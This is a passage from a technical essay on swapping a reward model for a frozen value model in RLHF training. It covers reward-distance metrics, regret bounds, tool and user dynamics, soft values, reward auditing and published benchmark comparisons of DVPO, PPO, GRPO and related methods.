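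A developer can calibrate the distance estimate by shaping the old reward with a random potential and estimating its distance from the unshaped original. The true distance is zero, so the result shows what estimate to expect for equivalent rewards at that sample size.

### Low test error and high regret

More familiar measures are accuracy on held-out comparisons and average error on held-out answers. Skalse and colleagues object that these cover only the test distribution, and that optimising a reward moves the policy away from that distribution.

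A small error in the value model can cause the maximum regret. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible one-token answers, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The value model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2. It ranks 99.98 per cent of the pairs of good and bad answers correctly, and its STARC distance from the true reward under the uniform policy is only 0.04. But the optimal policy for the value model always writes that worthless answer, so the regret is 1, the maximum possible.

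The soundness theorem still holds, because its constant grows with the number of answers. In the bound 2√T · n · d, the size n is now 50, so regret is at most 4, which is too loose to guarantee anything. Keeping regret below 0.1 would require a distance below 0.001. Real text has far more than 10,000 possible answers, so a small distance never proves low regret unless it is zero.

Gleave and colleagues designed a similar test case to mislead EPIC, using a maze where an agent must steer around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward fitted to labels and one fitted to preferences.

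| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward on a random policy's data, and better still on an expert's data, because the expert goes straight to the goal. Only data from a mixture of the two policies reveal Mirage's flaw, because the mixture gets past the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test, including the rollout method, can miss a flaw in situations its data don't cover.

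Unlike a fixed test set, a policy in training moves toward such places. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimizing an imperfect reward past some point often lowers the true one, across a wide range of environments, and derives a rule for stopping early. A frozen value model is also reused to train a fresh policy, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that learned rewards can fail when reused this way, even if the policy trained alongside them did well.

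Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks answers, whereas the strength of the gradient depends on how much the scores vary among the answers the policy currently writes. A reward distance can detect a signal that shrinks some gaps between scores more than others, but not one that shrinks them all by the same factor.

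### Estimating a distance over text

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC and DARD can give very inaccurate distances when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions. They argue that STARC doesn't solve the problem, because computing a value function can take as much computation as training a policy. They didn't test language models, but the problem may apply there too, because any sample of text contains only a tiny share of the possible answers.

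With text, a developer can compare the total reward of each answer rather than the reward at each token, because shaping cancels over a finished answer, apart from a constant set by the starting state. Gleave and colleagues used this approach as a baseline, measuring the Pearson distance between the total rewards of whole episodes. It failed when episodes started from different states, because the constants then differed. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers removes the constants.

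In the example, the correlation with the original totals is 1 for value differences, 0.99 for raw Q and 0.85 for the misjudged scores. The Pearson distances are 0, 0.07 and 0.28, in the same order as before. With many prompts, the developer should subtract each prompt's average from its scores but compute a single correlation over all the answers. Doubling the scores on half the prompts changes the ordering of policies but leaves the correlation within each prompt unchanged.

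The remaining difficulty is choosing which answers to use in the comparison. Samples from the reference policy are easy to get but resemble the random policy's data in the maze. Adding answers from a policy already trained on the new signal may bring in some that the new signal overrates.

There are few published uses on language reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) borrow the standardising step in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained small reward models over four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the human annotators. To track how closely the small models approached the large one, they standardised the scores so that reward functions that rank policies the same way count as equal. They then compared the distributions of scores by maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. The match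 improved over the rounds, and combining the preference data from all rounds gave the best policies. Comparing distributions is a weaker test than comparing scores answer by answer, because two models can produce the same distribution of scores but assign those scores to different answers.

### When a distance of zero is not enough

All these distances compare rewards on the assumption that training adds them up over the whole answer, so they don't cover a frozen Q that PPO uses directly as the advantage. The coin-tosser's value differences are at distance zero from the original reward, but using them directly as the advantage still leads the policy to B.

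The distances also ignore scale, so they miss any change in the effective β. For a run with a KL penalty, the developer can skip the rescaling and use the largest error instead. If adding the best constant for each prompt brings the new signal within ε of the old one on every answer, the optimum for the new signal loses at most 2ε of the original penalised objective, because the penalty is the same under both signals. For the misjudged scores, the best constant is 0.05 and ε is 0.25, so the bound is 0.5. The actual loss at β = 0.1 is 0.20. As with the other bounds, the guarantee requires the largest error over all answers, and the largest error in a sample may be smaller.

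## Deciding what still needs a separate reward model

A reward distance compares two signals in one environment and for one objective. The environment and the objective can both change after a developer freezes a value model. A search tool may improve, users may start replying differently, or the developer may add a rule about harmful content. The table lists what a developer might then want to know and which model can provide it. The reward model here scores only finished answers.

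| Information | Reward model | Frozen value model | Condition for the value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a finished answer | Yes | Yes | It reproduces the reward model's scores at the last token |
| Forecast for a partial answer | Only by sampling continuations | Yes | The policy that finishes the answer behaves like the behaviour policy |
| Best next token under a KL penalty | Only by further computation | Yes | It holds soft values for the run's β and reference policy |
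| Quality compared across prompts | No | No | Extra data must fix the constant for each prompt |
| Worth of an action after a tool or the users change | Yes, from new samples | No | The odds of each reply must stay the same |
| Worth of an action under combined objectives | Yes, because scores add | Sometimes | All the values must describe one fixed policy |
| What the developer wants, apart from what the policy can do | Yes | Only at finished answers | The auditor ignores the values of partial answers |

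Even on finished answers, reward models and value models can have different strengths. Huang and colleagues trained one of each from Llama 3 8B. The two scored about the same overall on the RewardBench benchmark, but the reward model did better on easy chat comparisons (95.5 against 88.3 per cent), while the value model did better on reasoning (79.2 against 65.4 per cent).

### When tools or users change

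On the token tree, the policy's choice of token determines the next state, unless a tool or a user writes part of the text. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes this case for a language model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. At each turn, the policy writes reasoning and code, the environment samples a reply, and the next state is the whole history including that reply. The reward can still be a check of the final answer, which requires no model of the tool. With only such checks, the paper's method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH.

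Suppose that in the running example a tool writes the second token after A. It writes 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, and it succeeds half the time. A is then worth 0.5 whatever the policy does, so B, at 0.6, is the better first token. Now suppose someone improves the tool so that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which raises the value of A to 0.9. The reward model needs no update, because success still scores 1 and failure 0. A policy trained on fresh samples will learn to choose A. The frozen value model still returns 0.5 for A, and a trainer who uses that number as the advantage will teach the policy to choose B.

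Soft values stay valid when the policy changes, but they don't help here, since no policy controls the tool.

Summed value differences still rank the actions correctly after the change, provided the trainer counts the tool's reply. Under the old values, choosing A changes the total by −0.05, and the reply then adds 0.5 for success or subtracts 0.5 for failure. With the improved tool, A totals 0.35 on average and B totals 0.05. But training code for agents usually ignores tokens that the policy didn't write. Xiong and colleagues correctly mask them out of the loss, since the policy shouldn't learn to imitate the tool. If the code also drops the reward attached to those tokens, A always totals −0.05 and B scores higher. The trainer has to credit the reply's reward to the tokens that came before it.

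These jumps also make it easy to check the value model's odds. If the odds are right, the model's value changes by zero on average when the tool replies. In the example, the average jump after the improvement is 0.4, so the odds are wrong.

In a conversation, the randomness comes from the user's replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) notes that treating each turn as a separate problem ignores the need to plan ahead. A value model can account for later turns, but only by assuming that users will reply as they did in its training data. For example, a clarifying question is worth asking if users answer it, but much less useful if they leave.

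Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their value model's guidance is fixed and may fail where conditions keep changing. When they tested it on prompts from a different dataset, its accuracy fell from 68.1 to 63.3 per cent, still above the 57.5 per cent of a critic trained with PPO. But new prompts don't change how likely a tool is to give each reply, so this test doesn't show how accurate the model would be with a new tool. Huang and colleagues suggest periodically updating the value model with new preference data. A developer who has kept the reward model can instead use it to score transcripts collected with the new tool, without annotators.

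### Recovering the reward from the values

A developer who has deleted the reward model cannot always work it out from the values and then recompute everything for the new tool. Action values determine only the average reward over the states that can follow an action. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of those states change, the average under the new probabilities could be any number. For each number, some reward function has the right average under the old probabilities and that number as its average under the new ones.

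Suppose the developer has only the value of 0.5 that the model gave A before the tool replied. If success scores u and failure scores v, then 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5. The true scores, 1 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. With the improved tool, those pairs make A worth 0.9, 0.1 and 2.5. In fact, A could be worth any number L, with u = (L − 0.1)/0.8 and v = 1 − u. Knowing that all scores lie between 0 and 1 restricts L to between 0.1 and 0.9, which still doesn't determine whether A beats B.

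The theorem depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, the action values determine it. A score for a tool-using transcript does vary with the next state, since it depends on whether the tool worked. But the finished transcript includes the tool's reply, so the value model's outputs on that transcript still contain the reward. The developer loses the reward only if everything they keep comes from before the reply, such as stored advantages.

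Small errors in the assumed transition probabilities can also badly distort a reward inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that if these probabilities differ at all from the real ones, the usual methods can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward, where the maximum is 1. They add that restricting the set of possible rewards may weaken this result.

### Rewards that survive new dynamics

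Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) looked for learned rewards that remain correct when the environment changes. They call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered.

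Shaping can stop a learned reward from working after the environment changes. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from s, and suppose the reward includes the term γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s) but takes only s and a as inputs. If a later leads to a different state, the reward still uses the old one. The optimal advantage is such a reward. Fu and colleagues note that it is valid in the training environment, but its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do in that environment.

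"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that if the true reward and the learned one both depend only on the current state, a learned reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant. The learned reward is then disentangled for all dynamics, meaning that it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward even if the environment's dynamics change. The proof needs a chain of links between any two states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. The paper also proves a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

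Text doesn't meet the condition on links. A0 and A1 are linked because both follow A, but no chain of links joins A0 to B0, or A to A0. Making the reward depend only on the state wouldn't remove shaping anyway, because a partial answer contains its own history, so Φ(A0) − Φ(A) depends only on the state A0. The restriction that works for text is to reward only finished transcripts, as an ordinary reward model does.

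Fu and colleagues' algorithm, AIRL, trains a reward g(s) and a potential h(s) together. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, h becomes the optimal value function plus a constant. When the environment changes, AIRL keeps only the reward and discards this learned value.

In one experiment with small random environments of 16 states, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while a reward that could also depend on actions did little better than a random policy. In another, the experimenters shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. A policy retrained on the state-only reward scored 130, well above the −59 of a policy copied from the intact robot but well below the 316 of one retrained on the true reward. Even when nothing changed, restricting the reward to states cut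 AIRL's score on the HalfCheetah benchmark from 1,840 to 892.

Later work suggests that separating the reward from the values isn't always enough. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) used AIRL as one of its baselines in five simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics. Policies trained in the altered tasks did better when the reward was learned with an extra penalty for causal invariance. A language reward model may likewise score transcripts incorrectly if a new tool's output is unlike anything in its training data.

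### Soft values and luck

The closed form for soft values also fails when a tool's replies are random. Zhou and colleagues state the general recursion, which takes the same exponential average as the closed form over the policy's next tokens, because the policy can shift probability towards good tokens, but a plain average over the environment's replies, whose odds the policy can't change. The closed form applies the exponential average to both, so it treats lucky replies as if the policy could choose them.

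With the original tool and β = 0.1, the correct soft value of A is 0.5, and the optimal policy chooses A 27 per cent of the time. The closed form gives A a value of 0.931 and a probability of 0.965, so the resulting policy nearly always calls a tool that fails half the time. Its expected score is 0.50, below the 0.55 from choosing by coin toss.

For the same reason, predicting the whole distribution of final scores is no longer enough. Half the answers after A score 1 and half score 0 in both cases, but the soft value is 0.5 if a tool writes the second token and 0.931 if the policy does. The developer has to record who wrote each part of the text and use the matching average. The closed form remains exact for tools whose output depends only on their input, such as a calculator.

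Random tool replies also make DPO's log-ratios unreliable as a reward. When the model only generates text, the log-ratios, multiplied by β, add up to the answer's score minus a constant for the prompt. In the tool example, the optimal policy's log-ratio for A, multiplied by β, is −0.062 whether the tool then succeeds or fails. The policy's probabilities don't reflect the jump in soft value when the tool replies, so the log-ratios leave it out.

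### When the objective changes

Suppose the developer decides that A0 is somewhat harmful and deducts 0.5 from its score. With a reward model, A0 now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the B answers, at 0.6, become the best.

Adding optimal values gives a different result. A value model trained for quality gives A a value of 1, because the best second token is 0. Another, trained for the harm penalty, gives A a value of 0, because choosing 1 as the second token avoids the penalty. These values sum to 1, but the policy can write only one second token, and the best total it can achieve is 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the sum of optimal values is never lower than the best achievable total and is often higher.

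The values of one fixed policy do add, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The coin-tosser's values at A are 0.5 for quality and −0.25 for harm. They add up to 0.25, which is the correct value of A under that policy.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built on this principle. Several subagents each learn action values for their own reward, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. The agent reaches the global optimum if the subagents use Sarsa, which estimates values under the policy the whole agent follows, but not if they use Q-learning, which assumes that each subagent's later actions will be the ones it values most highly.

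Sarsa keeps updating its estimates as the agent improves, whereas frozen values remain those of the behaviour policy. If the harm penalty were only 0.1, A0 would still be the best answer at 0.9. But the coin-tosser's values would add up to 0.45 for A, so a policy trained on them as advantages would choose B.

Separate values can also explain a choice if they all describe the same policy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split rewards into meaningful types so that people can compare actions by their trade-offs. They found that many earlier algorithms produced inconsistent values for these types, so they used a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to the correct values. With the penalty of 0.5, the consistent values for A are 1 for quality and −0.5 for harm, both under the policy that is best overall. They show the trade-off, and their sum, 0.5, is what that policy can achieve.

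Soft values don't add either. At β = 0.1, the separate soft values of A are 0.931 for quality and −0.069 for harm. Their sum, 0.862, gives A a probability of 0.93, but the soft value of the combined score is 0.431, which gives a probability of 0.16. The sum is too high here, but it is too low when both objectives favour the same tokens. Predicting the distribution of each score separately doesn't fix this, because the combined soft value depends on how often high quality and harm occur in the same answer.

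A developer can still add an objective to a training run that uses a frozen value model. If the trainer sums value differences, the developer can apply a penalty from a separate harm model at the last token. A0 then totals 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the B answers total 0.05, so the new optimum is correct. If the trainer uses frozen values as advantages without counting later rewards or penalties, the penalty never affects the choice of A.

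### Auditing rewards and values

Auditors can't easily tell what a training signal rewards from the values of partial answers, because those values combine what the developer wants with what the policy is likely to do. A value of 0.5 for A could mean that every continuation is mediocre, or that half are excellent and half worthless. An auditor who saw 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B might conclude that the developer prefers answers beginning with B, although A0 has the highest score.

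A step in a mathematical solution can be correct even if a policy usually fails after it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways to label a step automatically. Both depend on the policy, because they have it finish the solution several times from that step. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any attempt does. If the policy succeeds from a step one time in ten, eight attempts give the step a 57 per cent chance of a hard label of 1.

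*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) argues that training on such labels produces a value model, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. The paper compares models trained on labels from sampled continuations, from a language model that judged each step, and from people. In one test, the models picked the best of eight solutions. In another, they had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The F1 score for this second test balances accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. The last column gives the share of correct solutions that each model accepted on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems.

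| Source of the labels | Training examples | Accuracy, best of eight | Finding errors, average F1 | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 54.4% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 95.4% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 86.3% |

The model trained on continuations was slightly better than the others at choosing finished solutions, though a simple majority vote did better, at 66.2 per cent. It was the worst at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, it marked almost half of the correct solutions as wrong, which makes sense if the policy that wrote the continuations often failed even after correct steps. But on easy GSM8K problems, where that policy rarely fails, the same model found errors better than the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. The human labels covered different solutions,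 so the labelling method may not explain all of that difference. The judge's labels and the continuation-based labels covered the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training on only the examples where the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. These made up about 40 per cent of the data, and the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

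A reward can also be hard to read if shaping has spread it over many steps. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose simplifying a reward before anyone inspects it. Their method searches over potentials for the shaped version that is easiest to read, for example the one with the smallest average absolute reward per step. Because the versions differ only by potential shaping, the auditor sees an equivalent objective.

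Applying this search to the coin-tosser's value differences in the original example, with equal weight on each token, gives a reward of 0.4 for writing 0 after A, −0.6 for writing 1 after A, and zero everywhere else. This removes the misleading preference for B as a first token, and the auditor can read off directly that A0 is 0.4 better than a B answer and A1 is 0.6 worse.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on small grid worlds and on a task where a car must climb a hill. When they disguised a simple reward with shaping, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy even after simplification. Because shaping couldn't remove this noise, Jenner and Gleave took it as a sign of real errors in the learned rewards. They judged readability from plots, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a language reward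 model. They also warn that a trained policy may differ from what the simplified reward suggests, because shaping affects learning.

Huang and colleagues claim that token-level values make their method easier to interpret. They illustrate this with two answers to the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?", one beginning "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The table gives the value after each token. The tokenizer splits "Beijing" into three tokens.

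| Answer | Be | ij | ing | is | not | an | island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.21 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Incorrect | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.18 | −0.62 | – | −0.48 | −0.13 |

They point to the high value of "not" and the low value of "is" in the incorrect answer as evidence that the model identifies the decisive words. But the two answers are identical up to and including "is", so a value model with the same inputs should give them identical values up to that point. "Is" gets −0.26 in one answer and −0.62 in the other, and the four shared tokens account for 43 per cent of the difference between the answers' summed values over the first seven tokens. The gap could arise if the network received a different sample of the policy's other answers each time, in which case the low value of "is" would partly reflect the model's estimate of the policy.

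The later values are also hard to read as forecasts. After "Beijing is not", the word "an" is an ordinary continuation, yet the value drops by 0.67. By the word "island", the false statement has a slightly higher value than the true one. This is a single example, and the model may still rank most answers correctly, but the example gives an auditor little reason to trust the values of individual words.

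### Forecasts for partial answers

A value model forecasts how a partial answer will turn out, which a reward on finished answers does not. A developer can get the same forecast from a reward model by having the current policy finish the answer many times with the current tools and averaging the scores, but this takes a lot of compute. If half the attempts score 1 and half score 0, the developer needs 100 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.05, which is half the gap between A and B. A value model needs only one pass, but its forecast applies to the policy and tools that produced its training data.

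Forecasts matter most before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A score from a model that scores only finished transcripts comes too late to prevent the action. Preventing it requires an estimate beforehand, and that estimate should account for how often this particular policy makes mistakes. A value model combines how desirable outcomes are with how likely the policy is to reach them, which makes audits harder but is useful here.

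A developer who freezes a value model can still keep the reward model. If the value model supplies the whole training signal, the reward model can stay on disk during policy training and use no GPU memory. When the tools or the policy change, the reward model can score new transcripts for training the next value model. When the objective changes, the developer can add the new score to the reward model's score before retraining the value model.

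## Testing the swap in a training run

A proof can show that a swap preserves the objective when the value model is exact, but learned value models have errors, and training moves the policy towards the answers whose scores those errors inflate most. A training run can show how much this matters if someone measures both the old objective and the quality of the new policy.

### DVPO on chat models

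Huang and colleagues tested DVPO, which uses a frozen Q as PPO's advantage, in two settings. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, to follow instructions, then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with rated answers. They used about 20 per cent of the data for reinforcement learning and split the rest between fine-tuning and reward or value learning. In the second, they started from two ready-made chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

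The baselines were PPO and two methods without a critic, GRPO and ReMax, which give every token in an answer the same credit. The second setting also included DPO. Language models judged the answers on all three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 report the percentage of answers that the judge prefers to those of a fixed comparison model, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length.

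These are the results for the base models.

| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuned only | PPO | ReMax | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MT-Bench | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.23 | 5.46 | 5.73 |
| 3B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.19 | 11.54 | 12.02 | 10.86 | 12.33 |
| 8B, MT-Bench | 4.87 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.91 | 5.01 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
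| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.79 | 11.14 | 9.62 | 10.27 | 11.33 |

The chat models improved more.

| Model and benchmark | Starting model | ReMax | DPO | GRPO | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 6.60 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 6.31 | 6.55 | 6.79 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 21.9 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 17.11 | 20.55 | 26.80 | 27.19 | 19.62 | 27.43 |
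| Llama, MT-Bench | 6.90 | 7.62 | 7.01 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.72 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.38 | 36.04 | 40.32 | 35.17 | 34.98 | 42.59 |

DVPO has the highest score in every row. It was also the fastest method per step on eight A100 GPUs.

| Method | 8B, memory per GPU | 8B, time per step | 3B, memory per GPU | 3B, time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
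| PPO | 79.0 GB | 70.2 s | 41.4 GB | 23.0 s |
| ReMax | 61.2 GB | 66.0 s | 26.9 GB | 44.1 s |
| GRPO | 64.4 GB | 57.9 s | 28.2 GB | 22.2 s |
| DVPO | 60.5 GB | 48.0 s | 27.5 GB | 13.0 s |

Most of DVPO's memory saving comes from not training a critic, and ReMax and GRPO save nearly as much in the same way. DVPO's clearer advantage over them is time, because it generates one answer per prompt, while ReMax generates two and GRPO generated five in these runs. For the 8B model, DVPO also peaked earlier than PPO, at about 800 steps compared with 1,250. Multiplying steps by time per step gives roughly 11 hours for DVPO and 24 for PPO.

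### Benchmark wins and the equivalence claim

Huang and colleagues justify DVPO by showing an equivalence: a frozen value model and a reward model lead to nearly the same updates. If that held in practice, DVPO and PPO would produce similar policies with similar scores. The 8B base results fit this, with DVPO ahead by 0.03 on MT-Bench and by less than 0.2 points on the other two benchmarks.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, PPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 20.6 to 36.3 but left AlpacaEval 2 almost unchanged, while DVPO raised both. DVPO's lead of 7.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to come from the choice of questions alone. Either PPO optimised poorly against its reward model in that run, or the two runs had different objectives. Determining which would require the scores that PPO's reward model gives to DVPO's answers, which the tables don't include.

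Smaller gaps may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated seeds or error bars. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so a score near 39 has a standard error of about 2 points, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. DVPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO on Arena-Hard is therefore weak evidence that it performs better.

DVPO and the baselines may also have been trained with different reward models. In the chat-model setting, an existing reward model called UltraRM scored the answers used to train DVPO's value model. Huang and colleagues don't state whether the baselines also used UltraRM. If the baselines used a different reward model, DVPO's lead could reflect a better reward model rather than a better way of using it.

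The KL penalty also complicates the comparison. All methods used a coefficient of 0.05, but DVPO rescales its values in every batch, so the same coefficient doesn't hold the policies equally close to the reference model. Huang and colleagues also tested DVPO with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.10 on the same three benchmarks, and 0.05 scored best on two of them. Scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 differed by less than 2 points across the coefficients, so choosing 0.05 for DVPO can't explain the large gaps.

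Huang and colleagues compared the two signals more directly. They trained a value model and a reward model on the same data and ran both on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| RewardBench category | Llama 3 8B, value model | Llama 3 8B, reward model | Mistral 7B, value model | Mistral 7B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.3 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
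| Chat, hard | 67.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| Safety | 66.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| Average | 75.5 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

The reward model and the value model have similar average accuracy, but they disagree about many pairs. If one is right on 79.2 per cent of reasoning pairs and the other on 65.4 per cent, they must order at least 13.8 per cent of those pairs differently. For Mistral on ordinary chat, the figure is at least 18 per cent. A policy choosing between the two answers in such a pair would choose differently under each model, so the two models don't have the same optimum. Neither model is consistently more accurate, since on safety the value model is worse with Llama but better with Mistral.

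Part of the disagreement may come from how Huang and colleagues scored whole answers. They combined the value model's outputs across all tokens, but a swap preserves the objective only if the output at the last token matches the reward model's. The benchmark doesn't test that output separately.

They also found that their value model ranked preferred answers above rejected ones more often than PPO's critic did at the end of training, 68.1 against 60.6 per cent for Llama and 64.5 against 57.6 for Mistral. But a critic has to predict the current policy's average score, which it can do well even if it ranks other models' answers badly. The comparison therefore shows that the pretrained value model predicts preferences better, but doesn't show whether it would make a better baseline.

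### Pretrained critics that keep learning

Several projects since DVPO pretrain a value model, but most keep updating it during policy training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied why PPO fails on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Developers often start PPO's critic from a reward model, which has only learned to score finished answers. Yuan and colleagues found that its scores tend to rise as an answer becomes more complete, which makes early tokens look better than they are. In their experiments, answers became shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began.

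Their remedy, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy, samples answers from it, and fits the critic to the final scores. It then trains the policy and critic together. In generalised advantage estimation, it uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 41.9 per cent with VC-PPO, compared with 5.6 per cent with ordinary PPO and 35.8 per cent with GRPO.

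In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added further changes and removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, with peaks of 60 to 61 in three repeated runs. Without value pretraining it reached only 11, the largest drop from removing any single change. In ordinary PPO, they set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's so that the critic would keep pace.

A third method replaces the critic's single output with written reasoning that ends in a prediction. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a validation error of 0.051 for such a critic after pretraining, or 0.056 without initial supervised fine-tuning. The paper lists a learning rate for the critic during policy training, so this critic apparently isn't frozen either.

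This evidence supports pretraining a value model before policy training, especially one initialized from a reward model. But none of it tests whether the value model can then stay frozen while the policy goes from solving few problems to solving most of them.

### Frozen value models

V₀ stays fixed, but it only predicts how likely a policy is to solve a prompt. It follows changes in the policy by taking as input a list of earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. Zhang and colleagues argue that DVPO's version of this idea, which gives the value model samples of the policy's writing, may fail when different policies begin their answers in similar ways.

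One test used AUC to measure how well V₀ separated solved from unsolved prompts while three policies trained. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen solved prompt higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, V₀ averaged 0.88 both in the first pass through the data and over the whole run. An ordinary value model trained alongside the policy started at 0.64 and averaged 0.83 over the run. For a 4-billion-parameter model, both value models averaged about 0.90 over the whole run. So a frozen model can track a changing policy if it keeps receiving fresh results, at least for whole prompts; V₀ doesn't assign credit to individual tokens.

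*V₀.₅* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses V₀ as part of a baseline, while a program still checks the answers. The trainer samples a few answers, each worth 1 or −1, and compares their average with V₀'s prediction. With k answers, it treats a squared difference of up to 1/k as chance and uses the prediction alone. When the difference is larger, it shifts weight to the sampled average.

If three of four answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, the average reward is 0.5. If V₀ predicted 0.2, the squared difference is 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so the baseline is 0.2. If V₀ predicted −0.9, the sampled average gets a weight of 0.87 and the baseline becomes 0.32. The trainer can also draw more answers when V₀ and the sampled average disagree. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO and another critic-free method, in some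 cases by more than 10 per cent. Because the method keeps the real reward, these results support using frozen baselines but not removing the reward model.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of removing the reward, using a frozen critic to supply both the score and the baseline. The control was ordinary PPO with checked answers. Both runs used the same starting policy, prompts and settings. After 300 steps, the team compared the policies on three sets of competition problems and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions.

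| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| PPO with checked answers | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| Frozen critic, half the answers checked | 22.7 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Frozen critic, no answers checked | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

The final scores are close to each other, but they are also close to the starting policy's score. That policy had already had 700 steps of PPO, and further training improved it by only 1.8 points with checked answers and 1.1 points with the frozen critic. The critic came from step 800 of the same PPO run, so it had been trained on a better policy than the one it was first used to train. The test favoured the frozen critic, since its values had little time to go out of date. It shows that a good frozen critic can continue a run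 that has nearly levelled off, but it doesn't show how well one would work over a whole run.

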